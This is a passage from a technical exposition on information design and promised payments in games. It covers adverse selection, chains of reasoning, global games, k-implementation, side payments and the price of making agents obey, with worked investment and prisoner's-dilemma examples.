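No other way of ordering the agents does better. When both are in the line, one is first and the other second, so their gains total 1.5 in the good state and −2.5 in the bad state, whatever the order. The good state therefore contributes at most 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the sum of the two agents' conditions. This is enough to offset the losses in the bad state only if the probability that the state is bad and both agents invest is at most 0.6/2.5 = 0.24.

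| Policy | Probability that both invest | Each owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, favourable selection | 0.8 | 0 |
| Private signals, adverse selection | just under 0.64 | about 0.16 |
| Public report, adverse selection | just under 0.533 | about 0.27 |
| Full disclosure | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The owners do better when the mediator has to plan for the worst, because it must then give their agents better reasons to invest.

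### The theorem and the chain of reasoning behind it

Morris and colleagues prove that any outcome a mediator can implement under adverse selection gives each state its prior probability and satisfies both obedience and sequential obedience. An outcome that meets these conditions can be implemented if acting is dominant for every agent in some state and the outcome sometimes has all of them act in that state. In the investment example, this is the good state, where investing is profitable even for an agent that invests alone.

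Some condition of this kind is necessary, because if no agent would act alone in any state, "nobody acts" is an equilibrium whatever the mediator reveals. A somewhat weaker condition also suffices, in which one agent would act alone in some state, another would act in some state if the first did, and so on through the group.

Any policy that works must satisfy sequential obedience. Under such a policy, the process that starts with nobody acting produces an order in which the agents switch. Each agent strictly gains by switching, counting only those that switched earlier. Averaging these gains over all the signals an agent might have received gives the sequential obedience condition.

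The other direction needs signals that set off a chain of reasoning. The following policy is enough for the investment example. The last two columns give the probability of each combination of signals and state.

| A hears | B hears | Project good | Project bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | "Invest" | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| "Fair" | "Invest" | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| "Stay out" | "Stay out" | 0 | 0.36 |

(The mediator should move a tiny amount of probability from 0.08 and 0.16 to 0.36, so that each agent below strictly prefers to invest.)

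When A hears "strong", the chance of a good project is 0.24/0.32 = 0.75, so A invests even if it expects B not to. B hears "invest" with probability 0.64, and in half of those cases A has heard "strong", so B knows that A will invest at least half the time. When B hears "invest", the chance of a good project is 0.4/0.64 = 0.625, which is just enough for B to invest. A can work this out, so when it hears "fair" it knows that B will invest. The chance of a good project is then only 0.5, but that is enough for A to invest because B is certain to.

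In the policy's only equilibrium, both agents invest with probability just under 0.64. Each agent is first in line half the time, A when it hears "strong" and B when A hears "fair".

### Beliefs about beliefs

Agent A invests at a belief of 0.5 if it hears "fair", but a public report that led to the same belief would not guarantee that it invests. The difference comes from A's *higher-order beliefs*, meaning its beliefs about B's beliefs. A knows that B is more optimistic than A is, and that B thinks A may well have heard "strong".

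In *On Information Design in Games* (2020), Mathevet, Perego and Taneva treat the mediator as choosing these beliefs directly. For two identical agents and two states, they solve the adverse-selection problem with a policy that needs at most three signals per agent.

The general proof by Morris and colleagues uses many more messages. The mediator draws a whole number m from a distribution so spread out that m and m + 1 are almost equally likely, and sends each agent m plus its place in line. An agent that receives 8 can't tell whether m was 7 and it is first, or m was 6 and it is second. In the dominant state, the mediator instead sends every agent a very low number with some small probability. An agent that receives one of these numbers is nearly sure that the state is dominant, so it acts. Agents with the next number up know this and act as well, and the same reasoning applies to each higher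 number in turn. Ariel Rubinstein used a similar device in his 1989 "electronic mail game", where a tiny doubt about payoffs affects every level of belief.

*Global games*, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, achieve something similar with noise. Each agent sees the state with a small private error, so it can't be sure exactly what the others have seen. *Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) turns this into a signalling policy for a very large group of identical agents, where higher states make acting more attractive. The mediator first announces whether the state is above a threshold. If it is, the mediator draws a number and gives each agent a slightly inaccurate reading of it. The mediator draws from the highest range only in states where acting is dominant.

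Agents with readings in the top range act. An agent just below that range does not know how its reading ranks, so it considers every share of the other agents, from none to all, equally likely to have higher readings. If acting is better on average under that belief, the agent acts, and the same reasoning applies to each lower reading in turn, down to the lowest. The mediator sets the threshold as low as this reasoning allows. The same signals then work for any payoffs with that threshold.

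Believing that every share is equally likely in a large group corresponds to being first in line half the time with two agents. Suppose many agents could invest in the project, and each investor lost 0.5 times the share of the others that stayed out. An agent's average place in line would still be the middle, so the mediator could guarantee joint investment with the same probability, just under 0.64.

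### Unequal agents and many states

When agents have unequal costs, the mediator needs to put some of them first more often than others. In the main example of Morris and colleagues, investing costs one agent 7 and the other 8. An agent that invests gains 3 if the other also invests and 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time. Under favourable selection, the mediator can get the low-cost agent to invest always and the other 90% of the time, for an average of 1.9 investors. Under adverse selection, it can guarantee an average of just under 1.5 with private signals and about 1.29 with public ones. To get that close to 1.5, it puts the low-cost agent first two-thirds of the time.

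In the 1.5 policy the two agents always do the same thing, even though one is easier to persuade. This is also true in other games if the agents aren't too different, the mediator values joint action enough, and the game has a *potential*, which means the total gain from moving a group of agents to acting doesn't depend on the order in which they move. The mediator can then find its best policy without solving a large linear program. It has all the agents act in every state where the total gain is positive, then adds the other states, starting with those that have the smallest loss per unit of benefit to the mediator, until the average total gain reaches zero.

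*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) applies this rule to simulated vaccination and technology-adoption problems. In both, the rule gave the same answer as the linear program. Policies that satisfied only ordinary obedience had higher predicted welfare, but agents playing the smallest equilibrium would not achieve it.

Farhadi and Chli also treat the line as a real rollout, in which the mediator invites agents one after another. Whether this helps depends on what the agents see. If they learn their place in line but not the earlier moves, the first agent knows it is first, and the averaging that produced 0.64 no longer applies to it. If B instead sees A's move before choosing its own, B will follow A into the project at any belief above 0.5. A can then safely invest first, and even a public report guarantees joint investment with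 probability just under 0.8. A mediator that can make agents move in turn and show each the previous move therefore hardly needs private signals here.

Timing can also help when the information is public. *Informational Puts* (2024) studies a mediator that releases public information over time and can commit to releasing more if agents deviate from the intended path. In that setting, private information often does no better than public information.

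Private signals can also lose their advantage over a public report if they leak. Morris and colleagues consider a mediator that must allow for the agents' information leaking among them in the most damaging way. This mediator can guarantee only what a public report could, so in the investment example its guarantee falls from 0.64 back to 0.533. A mediator that can promise money could instead insure each agent against the loss from investing alone.

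### How many steps the agents have to take

All of this assumes that agents can follow the chain of reasoning to its end. Suppose instead that they start by expecting nobody to invest and take only a few steps, at each one finding the best response to the behavior predicted in the previous step.

With one step, an agent invests only if it would do so alone, so the most the mediator can achieve is just under 0.533. With two steps, it can achieve just under 0.622. When the project is good, the mediator tells one agent, chosen by coin toss, "strong" and the other "fair". When the project is bad, it does the same with probability 2/9, and tells both agents "fair" with probability 4/27. With three steps, the mediator can achieve the full 0.64 using the policy with A and B above, and further steps don't increase this.

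So the agents don't have to reason deeply in this example, though the signals have to suit them. Suppose the mediator instead uses the general construction, aims for 0.63, sets aside 0.01 of the good state and gives m = 0 a probability of 0.001. Then m is above 690 about half the time, and the agents would need hundreds of steps to reach the same decision that three steps can produce.

Designing a policy for more steps than the agents take can also backfire. If the mediator uses the three-step policy on agents that take two steps, A invests only when it hears "strong", and B invests alone half the time it is told to invest. If the agents take one step, B never invests, so they never invest together. A public report that raises the chance of a good project above 0.75 works if the agents take at least one step.

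Longer chains are necessary when the dominant state is rare. Suppose 999 projects in 1,000 are routine. A routine project pays each agent 1 if both invest, but an agent that invests alone loses 0.5. The remaining project pays at least 0.5 to anyone who invests. Starting from that project, the mediator can roughly double the probability covered with each further signal, so about ten steps are enough to guarantee joint investment in every project. Under the same signals, agents that followed the chain for only three steps would invest together less than 1% of the time. Morris and colleagues show more generally that if "nobody acts" is a strict equilibrium in every other state, then for any fixed limit on the number of signals, the guarantee shrinks to nothing as the dominant state becomes rarer.

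The starting point matters as much as the number of steps. Economists who study *level-k* reasoning, in which each level best-responds to the one below, often use a different starting point. In the version *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes, a level-0 agent picks each action with equal probability. A level-1 agent expects this of the other agent, so it will invest once the chance of a good project exceeds 0.625, as will agents at every higher level. The mediator could then get just under 0.64 with a simple public report.

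*Common knowledge* means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People seem to find such long chains of belief hard to handle. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 participants on a two-person coordination game. The participants had great difficulty accepting that no finite number of these levels amounts to common knowledge. People who treat a few levels as enough might follow a favourable report that the theory says they could safely ignore, which would help the mediator.

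Language models may struggle to infer how deeply another agent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four models on games in which each level of reasoning, up to the tenth, leads to a different action. The models did well when the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Their best responses were usually correct, and their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps. For a mediator's chain, overestimating the other agent's depth does no harm, since agents that take more steps invest after at least as many signals. Underestimating it can stop the chain, because an agent that thinks the other will give up early has reason to stay out.

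## Payments that are promised but not made

If a mediator promises to cover an agent's loss from investing alone, the agent can decide to invest without predicting what the other agent will do.

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two agents that each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast provider to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The mediator wants agent 1 to choose fast and agent 2 to choose slow. It promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 10 if both choose slow. If agent 2 chooses fast, agent 1 now gets 13 from fast and 4 from slow. If agent 2 chooses slow, agent 1 gets 6 from fast and 2 from slow. Fast is therefore dominant for agent 1. Slow is dominant for agent 2, which gets 4 rather than 3 if agent 1 chooses fast, and 12 rather than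 6 if agent 1 chooses slow. The agents therefore choose as the mediator wants, and it owes them nothing because they choose different providers.

In general, the mediator's promises are a *k-implementation* of a target if they meet two conditions. First, once the agents take the promised payments into account, the only undominated actions are ones that lead to the target. Second, the mediator never pays more than k in total when the agents choose undominated actions. The price of the target is the lowest such k, or the infimum if there is no lowest.

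### The price of a single combination of actions

Let z be the combination of actions the mediator wants, zᵢ agent i's part in it and z₋ᵢ everyone else's. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that its price is

k(z) = ∑ max [uᵢ(bᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the agents and the maximum over all of agent i's actions bᵢ, including zᵢ. To find the price, the mediator works out the most that each agent could gain by deviating alone, and adds up the results.

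It cannot pay less. If zᵢ is agent i's only undominated action, it must be at least as good as any bᵢ when the others play their parts. With vᵢ for the payment to agent i, this means that

uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) + vᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, z₋ᵢ) + vᵢ(bᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

The last term cannot be negative, because the mediator cannot fine anyone. So the payment to agent i at z must be at least what the agent would gain by switching to bᵢ.

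The mediator also never needs to pay more. Suppose it promises each agent i a payment only for playing zᵢ. If all the others play z, the payment equals the most agent i could gain by deviating. If any other agent departs from z, the payment is large enough to make zᵢ strictly better than every alternative. Then zᵢ is never worse than an alternative and sometimes better, so it is dominant. Every agent therefore plays its part of z, and the mediator never has to pay what it promised for the other cases.

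The sum is zero exactly when no agent can gain by deviating alone, so a combination of actions has a price of zero if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

The lower bound depends only on what each agent could gain by deviating while the others play their parts in z, so a mediator would have to pay just as much merely to make z *an* equilibrium. To make z dominant, so that each agent's best action no longer depends on what it expects of the others, the mediator must promise more, but it doesn't pay more when the agents play z.

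### Paying for cooperation

In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so the mediator must pay each agent 2, or 4 in total, to get both to cooperate. It must also promise 1 to a lone cooperator, who would otherwise do better by defecting too.

| An agent's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
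|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 2 | 0 + 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

These payments make the two actions exactly equal. Raising the promise to the lone cooperator slightly above 1 makes cooperation dominant, at no cost, since neither agent ends up cooperating alone. The 4 is a real expense, and if the agents play every day, the mediator has to pay it every day. (The version of the game used earlier has the same price, because the gain from defecting on a cooperator is again 2.)

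### Insuring a lone investor

The mediator pays much less in the investment example. With information alone, it can get both agents to invest 80% of the time under favourable selection, but it can guarantee just under 64%. It could instead use the 80% policy and promise each agent 0.01 for following a recommendation to invest, plus another 0.5 if the other agent doesn't invest.

| Payoff of an agent that hears "invest" | The other invests | The other stays out |
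|---|---|---|
| Invest, no payments | 0 | −0.5 |
| Invest, with insurance and bonus | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

An agent told to invest now does strictly better by investing, whatever the other agent does. An agent told to stay out would lose at least 1 by investing, so it needs no payment. In the only remaining outcome, both agents invest 80% of the time. The mediator pays two bonuses whenever it recommends investing, an average of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 per round, and it can make the bonus as small as it likes.

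The tiny bonus matters because, with insurance alone, an agent that hears "invest" expects 0 from either action, whatever the other agent does. Every combination of actions is then an equilibrium, including one in which the same agent always invests alone and the mediator pays it 0.5 each time.

The mediator can also avoid the bonus by aiming for joint investment slightly less often. Under the cautious policy, where both agents are meant to invest 76% of the time, an agent that hears "invest" expects a payoff of about 0.05 if the other invests too. With insurance of 0.5, it expects the same payoff if it invests alone. Investing is then strictly dominant, so both agents invest and the mediator pays nothing.

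Insurance also removes several difficulties of guaranteeing an outcome with signals. The mediator can announce its recommendation publicly, so leaks do no harm, and each agent has to compare only its own two actions. If the agents can reason one step further, the mediator needs to insure only one of them. The insured agent will invest whatever happens, and the other, knowing this, will invest for the bonus.

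For games without a hidden state, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that every correlated equilibrium has a price of zero if the mediator can send the agents correlated signals. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) combines a small bonus with compensation for other agents' deviations in the same way, but for agents that learn from repeated play.

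### When several outcomes would do

A mediator may accept any of several combinations of actions. In the example with two service providers, it might not care which agent gets the fast one. Accepting more combinations can lower the amount the mediator pays, but it makes the cheapest payments much harder to find. A promised payment costs nothing only if the agents never reach the combination it applies to, and which combinations they reach depends on all the other promises.

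Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that this problem is NP-hard contained an error. *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gave correct proofs for games with six agents, and for games with two agents if a random mixture of actions can count as dominating another action. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) showed that the problem is NP-hard with two agents even without mixtures, and even if the mediator only wants to know whether it can avoid paying anything. The hard part is choosing which acceptable action should dominate each unwanted one. Deng and colleagues describe the problem as NP-complete, which would also mean that a proposed solution is quick to check, but Chen and colleagues note that nobody has published a full proof of this.

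Workable methods exist for games of moderate size. Deng and colleagues minimise the largest payment to any single agent instead of the total. This problem is also NP-hard, but it can be written as an integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers). With n agents, the total payment in its solution is at most n times the minimum possible. They tested a version of the program on 500 random games with two agents and ten actions each. On average, its total payment was within 1% of what an exhaustive search found. The program took about 0.09 seconds for games of this size, while the search took nearly ten minutes with only nine actions each.

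Deng and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for minimising the largest individual payment in games like the investment example, where higher actions by some agents make higher actions more attractive to the others. The method works if each agent's acceptable actions form an unbroken range.

### What a promise requires

The mediator must be able to pay in cases it expects never to occur. With two investors, the most it could owe in a round is 0.51, to an agent that invests alone. The potential bill grows with the size of the group. Suppose there are 100 agents, and each investor loses 0.5 times the share of the others that stay out. The insurance would cost the most if exactly half the agents invested. The mediator would then owe 50 × 0.5 × 50/99, or about 12.6, before bonuses.

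Most of the theory ignores this problem. For example, *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) requires every promised payment to be finite but sets no budget.

The agents must also believe the promise. If they think there is only a 90% chance that the mediator will pay, an agent that hears "invest" and expects to be alone faces an expected loss of about 0.04, so it is again an equilibrium for both to stay out. The mediator could offer insurance of 0.56 to make up for their doubts. But if they doubt that it has the reserves to pay, a larger promise may be even less believable.

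The agents can check that their bonuses arrive, but they learn little from experience about whether the mediator would compensate a lone investor, because when that promise works, no one invests alone. They also have some reason to doubt the promise, since once an agent has invested alone, paying it can no longer change what anyone does in that round. A mediator that wasn't bound by its promise would therefore have an incentive to keep the money.

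Finally, the mediator has to observe the actions it pays for. In the investment example, it must see who invested, but nobody has to verify whether the project was good, because being the only investor costs an extra 0.5 either way.

Payments of any size may fail if they cannot depend on something an agent knows privately. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent should take one action after one private signal and a second action after another. After the first signal, making the first action dominant requires paying at least 7 more for it than for the second. After the other signal, making the second action dominant requires paying at least 1 more for it than for the first. A payer that sees only the action must use the same payments in both cases, so it cannot meet both conditions. A mediator that sent the signals knows which one each agent received, so it has this problem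 only with information the agents got elsewhere.

Sometimes partial observation is enough. Monderer and Tennenholtz study auctions of several goods in which bidders follow a convention about which bundles to bid on separately. The payer can't see what the goods are worth to a bidder, but it can see whether a bid fits the convention. In these auctions, a bidder who follows the convention gains nothing by misreporting its values within it, so promises based on the form of the bid make following the convention a dominant strategy at no cost.

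Promises larger than necessary can make collusion profitable. In the example with two service providers, the agents get 6 and 4 if they do as the mediator wants, but 13 and 3 if both choose fast. Agent 1 could offer agent 2 a share of its 10, leaving both better off at the mediator's expense. Promises of just over 1 to agent 1 and just over 4 to agent 2 would still make the target dominant, without letting the agents gain by colluding.

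### When the agents pay each other

Agents that can make binding promises to pay each other might not need the mediator's money. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating, cooperation becomes dominant for both, and the two payments cancel out.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published 2005) explains why self-interested agents would not make these promises. In its model, the agents announce binding promises at the same time, see what everyone has promised and then act. The paper shows how the plan breaks down in a similar game about contributing to a public good, and the same argument applies to the payoffs used here.

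Suppose agent B promises A 2 for cooperating. Instead of making the same promise, A can promise B slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation, whether by A or by B. A now earns less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever B does, so A will defect. B can see this and cooperates, because cooperating earns it slightly more than 1 and defecting would earn it only 1. A ends up with almost 4 instead of 3. Either agent can gain this way, so the exchange of promises of 2 is not an equilibrium.

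Promises can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that the agents already had. Jackson and Wilkie give this example, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Top and Left form an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, 4. But the row agent can make Middle dominant for the column agent by promising to pay for that choice. The payment must be just over 2 if the row agent plays Top, just over 3 if it plays Bottom and a tiny amount if it plays Centre. The row agent then plays Centre, pays the tiny amount and keeps almost 3. Centre and Middle also form an equilibrium of the original game, so the formula gives a price of zero. The row agent is using the mediator's method to select the equilibrium it likes best, and the column agent can use the same method to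 select Bottom and Right.

For two agents, Jackson and Wilkie prove that an equilibrium survives if and only if each agent gets at least as much in that equilibrium as the agent could secure by being the only one able to make promises. An agent can always promise to return whatever the other offers and then add an offer of its own, so the other's promises cannot protect an equilibrium that gives the agent less than that amount. The insured investment plan meets this condition because an agent told to invest gets 0.01 if both follow the recommendation, and no promise to the other agent could get it more.

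The order in which agents make promises can matter too. Geffner studies pairs in which one agent knows the state and advises the other, who then acts. Such promises can sometimes replace a commitment to disclose information. But if both agents make promises at the same time, the pair can do worse than in any equilibrium without promises. If the informed agent goes first, their total payoff is at least what they would get from the best action chosen without knowing the state. If the uninformed agent goes first, some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total, but others may be bad.

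*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) avoids much of the trouble by making agents commit gradually. In each round, every agent can add promises up to a small cap. The agents then vote on whether to continue, and a single vote to stop ends the process. They then play the game with all the promises made so far.

In one example, two agents each decide whether to stay or move. They get 0 each if both stay and −2 each if only one moves. If both move, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. The highest total is 7, but the second agent will not move without payment. If the first agent could settle the matter with a single promise, it would offer only about 1. That would be enough to make the second agent prefer to move if the first does, but would leave the second with −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both stay.

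If promises are capped at 1 per round, the first agent can instead promise the second 1 more in each of six rounds, payable if both move. Both then move, and the first gets 4 and the second gets 3. If either departs from this plan, the other votes to stop, and both stay and get 0. The threat is credible because an agent that moves alone loses 2, and the promises made in one round are too small to make moving alone worthwhile.

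Geffner and colleagues prove that, from almost any Nash equilibrium and with a small enough cap, the agents can reach any division of the highest total payoff that leaves each of them strictly better off than before. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such division gives each agent 3, without the 4 from the mediator. The agents would still need someone to enforce the promises and end the process after a vote to stop, but a mediator could do both without spending anything.

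The theorem does not cover equilibria so fragile that one small promise could remove them. The process can also take many rounds, since the number needed in the proofs grows with a smaller cap and with more agents and actions. The result shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to find it and agree on how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split, for cases without an explicit agreement.

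## The smallest payment that makes up for what information cannot do

Insurance keeps the two agents from settling on a worse equilibrium, but it can't get them to invest more than 80% of the time. An agent that always invests expects to lose 0.2 a round even if the other always invests too, so to raise investment above 80%, the mediator has to pay money that it doesn't get back.

### The price of a target

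The *price* of a target is the smallest expected payment per round that makes every agent obey. In the notation of the obedience inequalities, it is

price = ∑ max ∑ ψ(θ) · σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) · [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)].

The first sum runs over every agent i and every recommendation aᵢ it might receive. The maximum runs over all of the agent's actions bᵢ, including aᵢ, and the second sum is the obedience sum with its sign reversed. The formula adds up the most each agent could gain by disobeying each recommendation, weighted by how often the mediator sends that recommendation.

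This result is derived here from the obedience inequalities, not quoted from the literature. As with a single combination of actions, the mediator cannot pay less, because it can't fine an agent for disobeying, so the payment for obeying has to cover the whole gain from disobeying. This holds even if the promised payments depend on the state and the recommendations as well as on everyone's actions.

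The mediator also never needs to pay more. It can promise each agent a fixed sum for following a recommendation and nothing for any other action. If the mediator sends a recommendation half the time, and the gain from disobeying it, weighted by that probability, is 0.1, then paying 0.2 each time the agent follows it is enough.

More elaborate signals can't reduce the payment the mediator has to make. If an agent takes the same action after two different signals, the mediator has to cover the agent's gain from disobeying after each one. Merging the signals leaves one gain to cover, which is never more than the sum of the two. It is often less, because a case where the agent does better by obeying can offset one where it does better by disobeying.

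The maximum includes the option of obeying, so no term in the price is negative. The price is therefore zero exactly when no agent gains by disobeying any recommendation, that is, when the target is a Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE). Any other outcome that gives each state its prior probability has a positive but finite price.

With one state and one combination of actions, the formula reduces to the one Monderer and Tennenholtz prove. In the game of Chicken, for example, an agent gains 1 by daring when the other yields, so the mediator must pay 2 in total to get both to yield every time. Recommendations alone can achieve a total payoff of at most 10.5 for the agents, and the payment raises this to only 12.

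With one agent, the formula matches a result by Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*. They show that, under any signalling policy, each recommendation has a threshold equal to the weighted gain above, and the agent obeys if and only if its expected payment for following each recommendation is at least that recommendation's threshold. If the payer can't charge the agent, they replace negative thresholds with zero. They also treat several agents, but only with two actions each. The formula extends to any number of agents and actions because each agent's inequalities take the others' obedience as given, so the mediator can calculate each agent's payment separately.

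### Why hiding the state is cheaper

If the mediator wants both agents to invest in every round, its recommendation is always the same and gives them no information. Each agent would gain 0.2 by staying out, so the mediator must pay each one 0.2 per round, or 0.4 in total.

Revealing the state triples the expected payment for the same target. The agents invest in good projects without payment, but each needs 1 to invest in a bad one, so the expected payment is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Their profits on good projects no longer offset their losses on bad ones. The extra 0.8 goes to the two owners, who can each expect 0.4 per round instead of 0.

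The mediator can reveal some information and still keep the expected payment at 0.4. It could use the policy that gets both agents to invest 80% of the time, admit in the other 20% of rounds that the project is bad, and pay each agent 1 to invest anyway. The expected payment is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This works because, when the mediator recommends investing, the expected losses on bad projects already offset all the expected profit from good ones.

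The mediator must pay more when the agents also get information elsewhere. If one agent can see the state, the mediator must pay it 1 in every bad round, or 0.6 on average, and must still pay the other agent 0.2. The total is 0.8, provided the payment to the informed agent can depend on the state.

### When the extra investment is worth the money

The mediator could also aim for something between 80% and 100%. Let q be the probability that both invest. The cheapest policy recommends investing in every good project, and in a bad one with overall probability q − 0.4. An agent that follows it gains 0.4 on the good projects and loses q − 0.4 on the bad ones, which leaves a shortfall of q − 0.8. The price for both agents is therefore

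2(q − 0.8).

No other policy is cheaper. An agent can't invest in good projects more than 40% of the time, so it must invest in bad ones with probability at least q − 0.4.

Each additional percentage point of joint investment costs the mediator 0.02. The mediator should pay only if a joint investment is worth more than 2 to it. In that case, it should pay enough to reach 100%, because the cost per point never rises. If the mediator cares only about its fee, each agent's fee has to exceed 1.

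The two owners also lose 2 between them when the agents jointly invest in a bad project, so the mediator pays for such an investment only when its own gain exceeds that loss. But it will use information alone to bring about bad investments even when the owners lose more than it gains. For example, if a joint investment is worth 1 to the mediator, it will steer the agents into two-thirds of the bad projects, and each of these leaves the mediator and owners together 1 worse off.

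Dual variables also explain the threshold. In the mediator's linear program, the dual variable of an obedience inequality measures how much the mediator would gain from relaxing that inequality by one unit. A payment of 1 relaxes it by one unit, so paying makes sense only once the dual variable reaches 1. In the investment example, relaxing both agents' inequalities by 0.01 costs 0.02 and allows 0.01 more joint investment. The mediator does not pay if that extra investment is worth less than 0.02.

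Dughmi and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a similar all-or-nothing result for one agent choosing among n actions whose payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. If the sender can pay but not charge, its best scheme is either the best one without payments or a rule that recommends, in each state, the action that maximizes the sender's payoff plus n/(n − 1) times the agent's.

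The rule gives extra weight to the agent's payoff instead of simply adding it to the sender's, even though money can move between them. Recommending an action that is better for the agent encourages obedience in two ways. It makes following the advice more attractive, and it makes the actions that the sender did not recommend look worse.

### Mediators that can also charge

So far, payments have gone only from the mediator to the agents. Dughmi and colleagues also study senders that can charge an agent for following a recommendation. If the agent would strictly prefer to obey without the charge, the sender can profit by charging up to the difference between the agent's expected payoff from obeying and that from its best alternative.

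This would let the mediator in the investment example pay for extra investment with the agents' own money. An agent told to stay out knows that the project is bad and that investing alone would lose 1.5, so the mediator could charge it up to 1.5 for staying out. If the mediator used these charges to reward investment, it could get both agents to invest 92% of the time while breaking even on average. Each owner would then expect to lose 0.12 per round.

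The arrangement in effect fines an agent for turning down a bad project, and it works only if the agent can't escape the fine by refusing to deal with the mediator. Dughmi and colleagues likewise consider charges reasonable when the sender controls access to the actions, as in their example of a fund manager recommending one of its own funds, but not when the sender only offers advice.

### What a guarantee costs

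A payment of 0.4 is enough if each agent expects the other to invest. If the mediator has to plan for the worst equilibrium, and can reward an agent only for its own action, the payment rises to just over 0.9. One agent needs a bonus of just over 0.7 so that it will invest even if it expects the other not to. The other agent can then expect the first to invest, so it needs just over 0.2.

Private signals can't reduce this cost. In any chain of reasoning that leads both agents to invest, one has to be willing to go first. The first loses 0.7 on average and the second 0.2, so the total averaged over the signals they might receive is still 0.9, whoever goes first. If the mediator accepts a lower probability of joint investment, it can use private signals to guarantee a probability just under 0.64 without paying, and each additional percentage point costs 0.025.

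Insurance brings the cost of the full target back to about 0.4. The mediator promises each agent just over 0.2 for investing, plus another 0.5 if the other agent stays out. Investing is then dominant for both agents, so both invest and the mediator never pays the 0.5.

| How the mediator gets both agents to invest every time | Expected payment per round |
|---|---|
| State revealed, favourable selection | 1.2 |
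| State hidden, favourable selection | 0.4 |
| State hidden, adverse selection, bonuses for own action only | just over 0.9 |
| State hidden, adverse selection, bonuses and insurance | just over 0.4 |

The same method works for any target with finitely many agents, actions and states. The mediator pays the price of the target plus a tiny bonus when everyone obeys, and promises a large sum to any agent that obeys when somebody else doesn't. If that sum is large enough, obeying is dominant. A mediator that can observe every action and make credible promises of any size can therefore guarantee a target for only slightly more than its price.

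### Finding the best mix of information and payment

The price formula takes the target as given. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo 2025) studies which target a sender should choose when it can both inform and pay a single agent. It extends concavification, the graphical method for working out how to persuade one agent.

To get the agent to take a particular action at a given belief, the sender must pay the difference between the agent's expected payoff from its favourite action and its expected payoff from that one. The sender can subtract this payment from its own payoff and choose the action that leaves it with the most. Luo proves that the sender only needs to do this at finitely many beliefs, the corners of the regions in which each action is the agent's favourite. The sender then plots the results and draws the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below those points.

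Luo illustrates the method with a manager who wants an employee to work on a particular project. The employee wants whichever of two projects suits them better, but only the manager knows which one that is. The employee can also turn both down.

| The employee's choice | Employee's payoff if the manager's project suits them | Employee's payoff if the other project suits them | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
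| The manager's project | 1 | −2 | 2.5 |
| The other project | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Let the employee's belief be the probability that the manager's project suits them, which starts at 1/6. Without payments, they choose the other project if this belief is below 1/3, neither project if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the manager's project if it is above 2/3. The corners are therefore 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

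At a belief of 0, the manager would have to pay 3 to get 2.5, so it pays nothing and gets 0. At 1/3, the employee expects −1 from the manager's project and 0 from either alternative, so the manager pays 1 and keeps 1.5. At 2/3 and 1, the employee takes the manager's project without payment, and the manager gets 2.5. The prior of 1/6 is halfway between 0 and 1/3, so the best the manager can do is the average of 0 and 1.5, or 0.75.

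To achieve this, the manager sends a signal that half the time reveals that the other project suits the employee. Otherwise, the signal raises the employee's belief that the manager's project suits them to 1/3, and the manager also offers a payment of 1 for choosing it. The manager would get 0.625 with information alone. It would get 0.5 with payments alone, because an employee who had learned nothing would want a payment of 2 to switch.

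The method also reproduces the threshold in the investment example, if both agents hear the same report and expect each other to follow it. The corners are now 0, 0.5 and 1. Let w be the value of a joint investment to the mediator. The mediator gets w at the upper two corners and the larger of 0 and w − 2 at the lowest. At the prior of 0.4, the height of the curve is 0.8w if w is below 2 and w − 0.4 if it is above.

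Luo's sender has a reason to withhold information because it can't charge the agent. If it could, it would sell the agent full information for all it is worth, then pay the agent to take the action with the highest total payoff.

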